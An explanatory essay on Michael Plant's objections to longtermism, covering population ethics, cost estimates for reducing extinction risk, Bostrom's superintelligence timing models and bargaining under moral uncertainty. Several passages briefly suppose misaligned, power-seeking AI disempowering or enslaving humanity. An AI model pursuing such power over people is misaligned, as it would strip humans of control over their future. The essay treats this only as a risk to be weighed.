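# Michael Plant's Critique of Longtermism and Existential-Risk Priorities

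## Who is Michael Plant, and why does he find the case for longtermism unpersuasive?

Michael Plant is a moral philosopher at Oxford who doubts that people trying to do the most good should put the far future ahead of people alive now. He thinks longtermists have not shown that anyone can steer events thousands or millions of years away, and he questions whether people who may never exist have the same claim to help as people who do. He researches cost-effective ways to make existing people happier.

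Plant studied philosophy at St Andrews and then did a doctorate at Oxford. His supervisors were Peter Singer, known for his arguments about animals and global poverty, and Hilary Greaves, who has co-written a defence of longtermism. In 2019 he founded the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much happiness they produce for the money. His biography there lists him as its research director and as a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre. Earlier, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre, he worked as Singer's research assistant and as a researcher for the politician Michael Fallon. A profile in Prospect magazine describes him as "an old-fashioned utilitarian", someone who judges actions by the wellbeing they produce. Many longtermists would accept the same label, but Plant disagrees with them about whose wellbeing counts and how much anyone can affect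 it.

### Longtermism and its neighbours

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It developed within effective altruism, a research field and social movement whose members look for the best ways to help others. Its best-known advocate is the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote *What We Owe The Future: A Million-Year View* (2022).

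Longtermists worry a great deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it. But a disaster that kills enormous numbers of people isn't existential if humanity eventually recovers, even after many millennia. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley cite two estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at about 1 in 1,000.

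How bad extinction would be depends partly on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people. On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of wellbeing in it. Adding a happy life raises the sum, so a long future full of happy people is vastly better than an early end. On person-affecting views, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. Creating a happy person is then not in itself an improvement, since nobody would have been worse off had that person never existed. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the idea behind these views in a 1973 slogan, that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. This idea is known as the intuition of neutrality, and it holds that adding a happy person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad.

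Extinction would still be terrible on a person-affecting view, because billions of living people would die, but the absence of everyone who would have come later would not count as a further loss. Plant leans towards a view of this kind, on which only people who are sure to exist count, though he also gives some weight to possible people.

### The thesis: no shortcuts

Plant's first long work on effective altruism was his doctoral thesis, *Doing Good Badly?* (2019). It starts from the movement's usual priorities: helping the world's poorest people, preventing global catastrophes such as nuclear war or rogue AI, and ending factory farming. The thesis focuses on the value of saving lives, the best ways to improve lives, and the method effective altruists use to rank the world's problems, rather than on the far future.

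Plant concludes that saving lives is less straightforwardly good than most people suppose, may not be good at all, and is not clearly a priority, partly because of what happens after the rescue. Someone who objects to meat because of the suffering involved has to weigh the benefit of saving a person against the harm to the animals that person will go on to eat. Someone who welcomes fewer births because they think the Earth is overpopulated has to explain why preventing deaths, which also raises the population, is good. Plant also concludes that people's own reports can measure happiness, and that treating mental illness may do more good per dollar than relieving poverty. He thinks the ranking method needs a moderate rethink, and that the revised method is less illuminating than its users hoped.

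That last conclusion bears most directly on longtermism. Plant argues for it in the thesis's fifth chapter, *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?* Effective altruists commonly compare problems by scale (how much good solving the problem would do), solvability (how far extra resources would go towards solving it) and neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). MacAskill has given the three factors definitions that multiply together:

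(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The units cancel, leaving cost-effectiveness. Suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 1,000 units of good, that 1% more money solves 0.2% of it, and that one extra dollar raises total spending by 0.001%. An extra dollar then does 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.2 units of good. Neglectedness matters because returns usually diminish. The first people to work on a problem take the easiest opportunities, so the value of further work depends on how many people have already worked on it.

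Plant asks where such numbers could come from. To estimate how much of a problem 1% more money would solve, a person must have in mind something the money would buy. Someone trying to do the most good must consider the best option available, not a typical one. Ranking problems is therefore much the same as costing particular solutions, except that it is done mentally instead of on paper.

Plant still accepts a quick first sift of problems. A donor can drop a problem without studying the options if every solution is hopeless, others will solve it regardless, or the problem is tiny. He compares this to choosing a holiday, where a traveller may rule out a whole country as too expensive but still has to pick a place to stay in one of the others. After the sift, he recommends rough estimates of the best solution to each remaining problem, and then explicit calculations. He worries that people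 discard a problem because nobody has yet thought of a good solution, and then never look at it again. He suspects this may have happened to mental health. Discussing the chapter online, he called his attitude "no shortcuts" and pointed out that a problem can be large and neglected because it is intractable.

None of this is a case against longtermism. Plant says effective altruists' method is not deeply mistaken. He expects the thesis to interest mainly readers who already think the practical priority is to make people happy, and he does not argue that those who prioritise something other than saving and improving lives should reconsider. But his demand for costed solutions also applies to longtermism. The far future may be vast and few people may work on it, but we can't tell from either fact what a dollar spent on it would achieve.

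### A key priority compared with what?

Plant (2023) reviewed William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* for the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. He found the book joyful to read but its case for longtermism "unpersuasive". MacAskill bases that case on three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill thinks these premises are simple and not particularly controversial, but that taking them seriously amounts to a moral revolution. Plant denies that "future people count" is uncontroversial, because almost all far-future people are hypothetical, but his other three objections would stand even if everyone accepted that premise.

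One of Plant's objections is that the conclusion does not follow. He parodies the argument by reasoning that philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, so "philosopherism" is true and improving philosophers' lives is a key moral priority. Almost any group could replace philosophers in this argument, and if nearly everything is a key priority, the phrase means nothing. MacAskill could have avoided this problem by defining "key priority" or by comparing the far future with a rival such as global poverty, but according to Plant he does neither.

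Jack Malde, a longtermist who writes about economics and ethics, published a long reply to the review. He partly concedes this objection but treats it as a complaint about the book rather than about longtermism. In his view, MacAskill may have been too vague about how much the far future should get, but was clear that it should get a lot more than it does now.

A longtermist can also repair the argument by adding a premise about numbers. This would distinguish the two cases, because there will always be few philosophers compared with all future generations. But numbers alone do not make something a priority, for the reason Plant gave in his thesis. The argument also needs a premise about what extra effort would achieve, and a comparison with what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

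In an online discussion, *Long termism vs existential risk*, MacAskill distinguished longtermism, on which the long term is one priority among several, from "strong longtermism", on which it is the top priority. He promotes the weaker claim because he is more confident of it and thinks that promoting it achieves almost all the value, since both claims support the same actions most of the time at present levels of spending. That is a fair defence while the far future gets very little money, but readers who accept the weaker claim still can't tell when to stop increasing that spending. Plant complained that MacAskill never says in the book how seriously they should take longtermism.

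### Has anyone ever changed the far future?

MacAskill assesses long-term effects by their significance (how good or bad the outcome is on average), their persistence (how long it lasts) and their contingency (whether it would have happened anyway). Plant found no historical case in the book that convincingly meets all three tests. MacAskill's longest example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists.

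Plant, who says he is no historian, finds this hard to believe. In the movements for women's rights, gay rights and animal rights, many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time. He thinks someone else would probably have had the ideas in *Animal Liberation* if Singer had not written it in 1975. It seems to him that without the people who led them, such changes would have come decades later. Even on the generous assumption that the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, their magnificent achievement would cover only 0.03% of the million years in MacAskill's subtitle.

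Malde objected that Plant merely reported his disbelief and never addressed the book's arguments for contingency. Plant answered that he had a limit of 1,500 words, that journals discourage reviewers from citing much beyond the book, and that he wanted to give the other side of a one-sided case. He had not tried to refute longtermism in a few pages. His answer explains the omission, but the review still gives a historian who thinks abolition was contingent no reason to change her mind.

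The more important question is what follows if Plant is right about abolition. He accepts that past failures need not predict future ones if something is different now, and Malde lists some differences. People can now destroy humanity, or come close to it, with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens and AI may add other ways. A community also now deliberately tries to influence the far future, which hardly anyone did before Derek Parfit's work in the 1980s. The point about technology seems much stronger, because extinction would be permanent. Trying to influence the far future is poor evidence of being able to, and Plant had already wondered whether longtermism appeals to people because they would like to believe they can alter history (his phrase is "altruism for megalomaniacs").

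Some longtermists share more of Plant's scepticism than this exchange suggests. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) reports a strong intuition that the effects of our actions fade, often within years and even more so over centuries. She had long seen extinction as the clear exception, but she grants that saving humanity this decade changes little in the long run if humanity dies out a few decades later.

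MacAskill's reply to Hutchinson creates a difficulty for longtermists. He puts the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars below 1%, partly because he expects that AI systems which had disempowered humanity would settle space themselves. He puts the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation above 50%, before allowing for how hard such effects are to foresee. If he is right, most of what longtermists can affect is whose values and which institutions become entrenched, and this is where Plant's demand for a precedent is hardest to meet. Instead of citing a precedent, longtermists have to argue that AI will break the historical pattern. Hutchinson notes, for example, that dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and that advanced AI might make rulers immortal. But new technology has also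 tended to upset the balance of power, and AI will bring a great deal of new technology.

Plant sees claims that our own time is unique as special pleading. He suggests that people always think this about their own time, and MacAskill himself has argued in an academic paper against the "hinge of history" hypothesis, the idea that we live in a pivotal period. Malde replies that longtermism does not require the present to be pivotal. "Patient" longtermists would invest money, build a movement and do research so that others can act when the pivotal time arrives. This position is coherent, but it still faces the problem of persistence, because the money and the movement would have to last, perhaps for centuries, with their purpose intact, and end up with people able to recognise the moment.

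### Would accepting longtermism change anything?

In his remaining objection, Plant asks what would be different if longtermism were true. MacAskill's recommendations include work on AI, pandemics, war and liberal institutions, all of which people already have reason to care about. Plant says longtermism might add to those reasons, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to make these causes the priorities. He notes that GPT-4 appeared between the book's publication and his review, which made artificial general intelligence "a very present concern". Because nobody can see far ahead, MacAskill also advises doing things that look robustly good now, which makes it even harder to see how near-term and long-term priorities would differ.

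Malde thinks they would differ dramatically. In an ideal longtermist society, schools would teach longtermism and everyone would use it to choose a career. Virtually the whole machine-learning community would work on making AI do what people intend, every philosopher would study how to improve the far future, and people would save far more than they do now. Poverty would still be very low, because a society that abandoned its members would be too unstable to plan. This would be a revolution, but it depends on giving the far future overwhelming weight, which MacAskill's modest definition does not require.

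Shulman and Thornley offer Plant unexpected support. They want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but they argue that the case for doing so does not depend on longtermism. They consider a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion, and assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under 9 billion, this cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 lives in expectation across 330 million people. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, and with a steep 7% annual discount because the benefit comes a decade after the cost, the package is worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The weakest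 part of the argument is the 0.1-point reduction, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. On these assumptions, the benefit to living Americans alone would not justify the cost if the true reduction were below about 0.08 points.

Passing a government's test also doesn't make the package the best use of a donor's money. Counting people everywhere, the package saves at least 5 million lives in expectation, at up to $80,000 each, or $16,000 each assuming the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more realistic. Plant's thesis cites estimates that certain health charities prevent a death for a few thousand pounds. This rough comparison doesn't settle the ranking, because the best measures in the package are surely cheaper than its average. But it shows how a donor could agree with Plant that catastrophes already matter and still need longtermism to justify putting them first.

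Since the review, the world has changed most in AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who discounts the future at 3% a year. At that rate, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today, and one a thousand years away counts for almost nothing. Even if the risk of an AI catastrophe were about 1%, the bottom of the range among AI experts, this planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it.

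Longtermists' rankings also support this, though the evidence is thin. MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026. They ranked the concentration of human power through AI first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth, all of which people alive today have good reason to fear. Topics with little bearing on the present, such as the governance of space, came last. As the danger from AI gets closer, the case for AI safety grows stronger and depends less on longtermism.

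MacAskill accepts part of this. He has written that a sane world would handle global catastrophic risk far better even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he doubts that longtermists and people focused on the near term agree on what is best to do, and he thinks any agreement is fragile.

It may already be breaking down over the speed of AI development. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who exist now. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would raise that to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year assumption, and would fall to about 33% if AI added only 20 years of life. When Bostrom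 lets safety improve with waiting, the best delay for existing people is usually less than ten years. In an online discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he declined to endorse this view all things considered, and called it one possible component of a more plausible view.

Research that makes AI safer is worth having whether or not one accepts longtermism. But a longtermist could consider a fifty-year delay in developing AI a small loss, even though most people now alive would die before seeing any benefit from the technology.

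## If only people who will exist anyway count, is preventing extinction still a priority?

Whether a fifty-year delay in AI is a small loss depends on who counts. If only people who will exist anyway matter, the case for preventing extinction has to rest on the roughly eight billion people alive now. That case can still be strong, depending on how likely extinction is, how much it costs to reduce the risk, and how bad death is for the person who dies. Plant's unusual view of death weakens this case more than most person-affecting philosophers would accept.

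### Why creating a happy person might not be an improvement

In *Cause profile*, Plant (2018) argued that mental illness may be a more pressing problem than most people recognise. A reader asked why he held a person-affecting view, since anyone who counts future generations would find the argument less compelling. Plant gave two premises: an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, and, for any person, existing is neither better than, worse than, nor as good as never existing.

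Plant supports the second premise with an analogy to height. One thing can be taller than another only if both have a height. The Eiffel Tower can't be taller than "nothing", because "nothing" has no height, which is different from having a height of zero. Similarly, an outcome can be better for a person only if that person exists in both outcomes being compared. Someone who is never born has no level of wellbeing, not even zero. He concludes that the value of creating a life can't be compared with the value of not creating it.

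The premises don't quite show that creating a happy person and not creating them are incomparable. They imply that neither outcome is better, but the two could be equally good. The difference matters if creating someone also slightly harms an existing person. If the outcomes would otherwise be equally good, the harm makes creating the person worse. If they would otherwise be incomparable, they may remain so despite the harm. The philosopher John Broome has objected that this sort of neutrality is "greedy", because it cancels out real losses.

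Plant's more recent answer avoids the problem. He took a quiz, published in *Population ethics is a big deal* (Dickens, 2026), that checks people's views for contradictions. One question compares two populations that are identical except that the second contains an extra, miserable person. Plant wrote that he was "sympathetic" to counting only lives that are sure to exist, and that if he were certain of this he would call the two populations equally good. Because he isn't certain, he judged the second population worse. Taken alone, his view is therefore symmetric: creating a person is neither better nor worse than creating nobody, whether that person would be happy or miserable.

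### Hypothetical people, and why we can't help them

To introduce the claim that future people count, MacAskill gives the example of a hiker who drops some broken glass. He argues that it doesn't matter whether a child cuts herself on it next week or in a century, because distance in time is like distance in space. Plant replies that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, while almost everyone in the far future is hypothetical. He asks whether we can harm James Bond, though he admits that Bond is fictional rather than hypothetical. Plant agrees that timing itself doesn't matter, and that if a particular person is sure to exist in the future, we should count her like anyone else.

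But hardly anyone in the far future is sure to exist. Each of us came from one egg and one sperm, and a slight change in timing would have produced someone else. A policy that alters when people meet, work and sleep will soon alter who is born. In Plant's example, a policy causes Bob to exist instead of Angela. This is not worse for Angela, who never exists, or better for Bob, who would otherwise not have existed. Plant thinks this problem, known as the non-identity problem, makes another of MacAskill's premises look false, because we can't make future people's lives go better if all we can do is replace some people with others. On the total view, creating Bob still makes the world better if he would be happier than Angela, even though it isn't better for Bob.

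Among those who hold person-affecting views, presentists count only people who exist now, while necessitarians also count future people who will exist whatever we do. Plant points out that, by the same reasoning, necessitarianism amounts to presentism in practice, because our choices change who comes into existence.

Malde answered with two cases. In the first, we burn fossil fuels freely and the Earth becomes much less pleasant, but the people who suffer from the heat would never have existed had we burned less. In the second, someone buries millions of landmines that will explode in 200 years. The mines will maim and kill, but burying them also changes who is born, so as long as the victims' lives are worth living overall, nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Almost everyone thinks burying the mines would be monstrous. Many philosophers reject person-affecting views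 because of cases like these, though Plant suspects they have done so too quickly.

The total view also has an ugly implication. For any population of very happy people, it ranks some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living as better. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion, and Plant says many of them still consider the total view a non-starter because of it. *It's Good To Create Happy People* calls the case against person-affecting views about as good as any in philosophy. But as Plant noted in his comments on the quiz, Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that several assumptions we might want to make about population ethics are inconsistent with one another. The problems with person-affecting views are therefore serious, but every theory has to give up something we might want to keep.

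Malde and Plant also disagreed about how many philosophers accept the intuition of neutrality. The review says "many" do and cites Johann Frick and Melinda Roberts. Malde listed eight prominent philosophers who reject it or lean against it, including both of Plant's doctoral supervisors. He also counted the signatories of a public statement on the repugnant conclusion, but this was a mistake, since they agreed only that implying the conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a view. Plant replied that a large minority in the seminars he attends favour person-affecting views, and he named seven philosophers who have written sympathetically about such views. But in the cited papers, Frick and Roberts defend an asymmetry, on which creating miserable people is bad although creating happy people is neutral, so the papers give little support to the symmetric view Plant leans towards.

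### Could a lasting bad future matter instead?

Malde also replies that longtermism doesn't depend on the view that adding happy people makes the world better. An authoritarian state might use powerful AI to control the world permanently, and we could want to prevent this without caring how many people the future contains. MacAskill similarly says in his book that if we accept the intuition of neutrality, it might seem much more important that the future is good than that it is long.

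Plant accepts that some case for longtermism remains even if neutrality is true, but he argues that neutrality is a severe challenge in practice, because longtermists mostly want to prevent existential catastrophes so that many happy generations can exist.

Plant could have taken the non-identity problem further. People living under a world dictatorship in 2300 would not have existed if democracy had survived, so if their lives are worth living, the dictatorship is not worse for any of them. Malde thinks the problem doesn't usually arise when lives are worse than not existing, as they might be if AI enslaved humanity. That is right if creating miserable lives makes an outcome worse, but on Plant's symmetric view it doesn't. Permanent tyranny is then bad only for people alive now, who might live under it for decades.

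Malde's reply does work for someone who cares how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Such a person can condemn both the tyranny and the landmines and still be neutral about whether there are any future people. Carl Shulman made the related point in an online discussion that a view counting future victims would have to focus on population sizes or counterparts instead of particular people. But accepting such a view means giving up Plant's first premise, because it allows an outcome to be better without being better for anyone.

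### What the living stand to lose

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* explains how the comparison depends on who counts. If only the present generation counts, going from peace to 99% killed is a much bigger loss than going from 99% to everyone. If all generations count equally, the second step is the bigger loss, because only extinction prevents every later generation from existing. A person-affecting donor therefore has an excellent reason to prevent billions of deaths, but no special reason to prioritise extinction over other disasters of this size.

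Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) estimates the cost of saving a year of life by reducing extinction risk, counting only people already alive. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so if everyone died, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total. Lewis assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the century, or 0.01% a year, and a project that spends $1 billion a year to cut that risk by one hundredth of its size. Each year's spending therefore lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, which saves about 247,000 life-years in expectation, at roughly $4,000 each.

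His model nevertheless gives a mean of $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. This is because he entered uncertain quantities as ranges, such as 0.5% to 2% for the one-hundredth cut. Dividing a fixed cost by an uncertain benefit raises the average cost per life-year. If a $1 billion project is equally likely to save 100,000 or 400,000 life-years, the cost is either $10,000 or $2,500 per life-year, which averages $6,250. But dividing $1 billion by the average benefit of 250,000 life-years gives only $4,000. A donor who wants to save as many life-years as possible should use the lower figure. The model's expected benefit is about 330,000 life-years, or $3,000 each, so the $9,200 mean makes the project look three times as expensive as it should.

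Lewis called this a good buy by the standards of healthcare in rich countries, but unlikely to be the best buy. The correction doesn't change that. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, was then saving a life for perhaps $3,000 to $7,000, or about $50 to $120 per year of life if the person goes on to live another 60 years.

Someone more worried about AI would have reached a very different answer even then. A commenter on *Intuition jousting*, Plant's post asking effective altruists to stop mocking one another's moral intuitions, supposed a 10% risk that AI kills everyone within 50 years.

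| | Lewis | Commenter on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 0.01% in one year | 10% over 50 years |
| Effect of $1 billion | Cuts the risk by 1% of its size | Cuts the risk by 1% of its size |
| Chance of extinction removed | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Lives saved in expectation | 7,600 | 8 million |
| Cost per life saved | About $132,000 | $125 |

Both calculations leave out distant generations, but their results differ a thousandfold because the commenter assumes that the yearly risk is 20 times higher and that the spending reduces it for 50 years instead of one. A strict presentist should adjust the $125 upwards, since many people alive today will die of other causes within those 50 years, but this correction is small compared with the thousandfold difference.

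More recent estimates of the risk still vary widely. In the written debate *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a participant writing as finm put extinction this century at well under 1%, MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at 1% to 5%, and Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90% without a global moratorium. The lower figures don't measure the risk that matters to a person-affecting donor, because the participants were discussing the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, and finm counted the survival of AI systems as survival. If AI killed every human being and then flourished, that would not be extinction on finm's definition, even though everyone who counts on Plant's view would be dead.

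If the risk to living people is only 1%, the bottom of the experts' range in *The Economics of p(doom)*, then on the commenter's other assumptions saving a life costs $1,250, which is still cheaper than using mosquito nets. But the assumption that $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk is a guess. Another commenter on Lewis's post described a model in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years cut the risk from 7% to 6%, at a cost of about £2 per year of healthy life, but then said that figure should be at least ten to a hundred times higher. Plant's demand for costed solutions is a strong objection here, and it would be just as strong if everyone accepted the total view.

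Another consideration in favour of the present-generation case is that work to stop an engineered pandemic from killing everyone would also help to prevent one that kills 100 million people. Such disasters are much more likely than extinction, and one commenter thought that counting them might raise the value of the work tenfold.

### What the living stand to gain

Bostrom's paper on superintelligence counts the benefits of AI as well as the danger. If success would give existing people 1,400 more years instead of 40, preventing an AI catastrophe saves 35 times as many life-years. Safety research that takes no extra time becomes even more attractive. But delay becomes harmful, because the 170,000 people who die every day would miss the benefits. For many settings of his models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology is available, then pausing for some months or a few years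 before full deployment, since researchers can make rapid progress once they have the system to study. A presentist who accepts his assumptions would therefore not simply minimise the risk of extinction.

Bostrom's models probably overstate the harm of short delays. They assume a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, so for the first few years the models count about three times too many deaths from waiting. With a realistic death rate, longer pauses would look better, particularly to younger people, who risk less by waiting. Age doesn't decide everyone's opinion, though. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

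### How bad is it to die?

All these sums rest on the deprivation account, on which death is bad because it deprives people of the good life they would otherwise have had. The younger the victim, the greater the loss. According to a commenter on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, many philosophers who hold person-affecting views prefer Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account. On McMahan's account, the years a person loses count for less the weaker her psychological connection to the person who would have lived them. A baby has almost no such connection to the adult she would become, so her death is less bad than a 20-year-old's.

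The commenter guessed that the discount might be about 2% a year. At that rate, Lewis's 32.5 lost years count as about 24, which raises his cost per life-year by only about a third. The discount affects radical life extension much more. It reduces the 1,400 expected years in Bostrom's simplest model to about 48, and the 40 expected without superintelligence to about 22, so the risk at which an immediate launch stops being worthwhile falls from 97% to roughly 54%.

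This account doesn't necessarily make preventing extinction a lower priority. Mosquito nets mostly save young children, whose deaths the account discounts most heavily, while extinction would kill billions of adults. If anything, the account favours improving lives over saving them.

Plant also finds it "rather plausible" that death is not bad at all for the person who dies, a view that goes back to Epicurus. On this view, neither the 247 billion lost life-years nor the 1,400 years that Bostrom offers counts as a loss. Extinction is bad for the living only because of what they suffer beforehand. A year of misery before extinction would amount to about eight billion person-years of suffering, which is terrible but far smaller than the loss on the deprivation account. If extinction were instant and painless, nobody would be harmed or left to grieve, so a disaster that killed half of humanity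 and left the rest bereaved would be worse.

A reader objected that Plant's argument about existence would also excuse murder, because if we can't compare existing with not existing, we can't say that a victim is worse off dead. The reader imagined killing someone on a desert island, with no hope of rescue and no effect on anyone else. Plant answered that the question of who counts is separate from the question of how bad death is. This is a good defense of person-affecting views in general, because a murder victim exists in both outcomes and we can compare a short life with a longer one.

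It doesn't help an Epicurean, so Plant offers a different answer. He suggests that our intuition about murder concerns duty, not value, since we think it just as wrong to kill someone with a month to live as someone with ten years. This answer is awkward for a utilitarian. If Plant allows a duty not to kill, he can also allow a duty not to bury landmines, and perhaps not to build AI that might kill everyone. Otherwise, the desert island and landmine cases both count against his view.

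### When extinction looks like an improvement

Many people with person-affecting sympathies accept the asymmetry that Frick and Roberts defend. It fits the common-sense view that we have no duty to have a child just because it would be happy, but have a strong reason not to have one whose life would be nothing but agony. The asymmetry is alarming when applied to the whole future, because extinction would prevent every miserable life to come, and the happy lives it also prevented would not count as a loss.

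Future suffering can outweigh the loss to the living even without extreme numbers. Suppose 100 billion more people will be born, each living 70 years, and one in 20 has a life as bad as an ordinary life is good. Their suffering comes to 350 billion life-years, more than the 247 billion that Lewis estimated the living would lose. Someone who adds up harms and benefits this way should want to "blow up the world", as a commenter on Lewis's post put it. Defenders of the asymmetry can reject this way of adding them up, or they can accept a prohibition on killing. A prohibition would stop them from causing extinction, but it wouldn't give them a reason to spend money on preventing it.

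*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that animals dominate the value of the world today because there are so many of them, and that their average welfare is probably negative. If so, the end of all life on Earth would be an improvement on person-affecting views. But humans may reduce wild animal suffering by reducing the number of wild animals, so an extinction that spared the animals could be worse than human survival. Lewis similarly argued that human extinction would look "pretty bad" on an asymmetric view if it led to another 100 million years of wildlife, but he warned that such estimates could easily change sign.

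Plant's symmetric view avoids these conclusions about future lives because it gives no weight to future misery or future happiness. But his answer to the quiz shows that he is unwilling to ignore future misery altogether.

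## How should someone unsure about future people divide their money?

Plant's answer to the quiz reflected doubts about his own view of who counts. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which means being unsure which moral theory is correct rather than unsure of the facts. Donors who can't decide whether future people count are in the same position, and Plant thinks they should usually divide their money.

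### When the highest stakes win

The most popular rule among philosophers who work on this problem is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is correct. The donor multiplies this value by how likely she thinks the theory is to be correct (her credence in it), adds the results across theories, and picks the option with the highest total.

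*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) illustrates the rule's appeal with a diner who would prefer factory-farmed meat to a salad. She is 60% confident that either choice is permissible and 40% confident that eating the meat is seriously wrong. It seems she should have the salad, because otherwise she would risk a serious wrong for a small pleasure. If she followed the theory she thought most likely, she would eat the meat. But she would then have to switch to the salad if she noticed that her 60% was split evenly between two theories, which is a silly reason to change her order.

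But taking stakes into account can also let a theory with almost no credence determine the whole decision, a problem known as fanaticism. Plant imagines someone who is about to give to the Against Malaria Foundation when she hears of an "Against Hell Foundation" that reliably converts people to a certain religion. She is almost sure the religion is false, but if it is true, saving a soul is worth incomparably more than saving a life, so under the rule she should fund conversions.

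Plant thinks the rule pushes donors towards longtermism in the same way. Nearly everyone should give the total view some credence, and the future may contain so many lives that even a tiny credence in that view is enough for longtermist causes to outweigh all others. Doubts about whether future people count would then make no practical difference.

### Dividing £1,000

In Plant's example "Poverty or Robots", a donor has 60% credence in the total view, on which the priority is preventing existential risk, and 40% in a person-affecting view, on which it is relieving global poverty. Suppose she has £1,000. Each £1 spent on poverty relief is worth one unit on both views. Each £1 spent on existential-risk work is worth 300 units on the total view and nothing on the person-affecting view.

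| Allocation | Value on the total view | Value on the person-affecting view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 to existential risk | 300,000 | 0 | 180,000 |
| £1,000 to poverty | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| £600 to existential risk, £400 to poverty | 180,400 | 400 | 108,400 |

For someone unsure about the total view, £1 given to existential risk has an expected value of 300 times her credence in that view, while £1 given to poverty is worth 1 whatever her credence. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she therefore gives everything to existential risk at any credence above 1 in 300.

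Plant prefers internal bargaining. The donor imagines a representative for each theory, gives each one a share of her money in proportion to her credence, and lets them trade. Here they have nothing to offer each other, so they spend £600 on existential risk and £400 on poverty.

Existential-risk work has some value even on the person-affecting view, because extinction would kill everyone alive, so calling it worthless on that view is a simplification. If it were the best use of money on both views, as it might be on the more pessimistic estimates of AI risk, both representatives would fund it and the donor would give it the whole £1,000.

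The 1 in 300 threshold also depends on the assumption that poverty relief is worth the same on both views. We could instead set the scales so that £1 spent on each view's best cause counts equally. The donor would then need a credence of just over 50% in the total view before giving everything to existential risk. Some philosophers deny that values on different theories can be compared at all. That is plausible for utilitarianism and a theory consisting of absolute prohibitions, but less plausible here, since poverty relief matters on both views because it makes living people better off.

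### What the representatives would agree to

If both theories favour the same charity, the representatives have nothing to negotiate. If their aims are unrelated, they split the money. If their aims conflict, they may agree on a compromise. Suppose one representative wants to save lives and the other, who thinks the Earth is overpopulated, wants to fund family planning to reduce the population. Their spending would roughly cancel out, so both do better by funding poverty relief if each considers it nearly as good as their first choice.

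Plant notes that a representative with £1,000 might not bother to compromise with one who has £1. But both would still benefit from a smaller deal in which each withdraws £1 from the contest and they spend the combined £2 on poverty relief.

The diner can't usefully divide her meal, so her representatives trade concessions over time. The one who thinks meat is permissible doesn't care much which meal she eats, so he agrees to the salad in return for something later, perhaps more charity work. He could insist on the meat, but he would then lose the other representative's cooperation when he needed it.

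Bargaining also makes morality less demanding. Singer holds that people in rich countries should give away much of what they have. Someone with 10% credence in that view would end up giving about 10%, or a little more.

### The moral marketplace

Hilary Greaves, Plant's former supervisor, and Owen Cotton-Barratt developed the first bargaining theory of moral uncertainty in a 2019 paper. They tentatively concluded that it was inferior to maximising expected choiceworthiness. Plant's post explained the idea through everyday examples and tentatively reached the opposite conclusion. In the published version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judged bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

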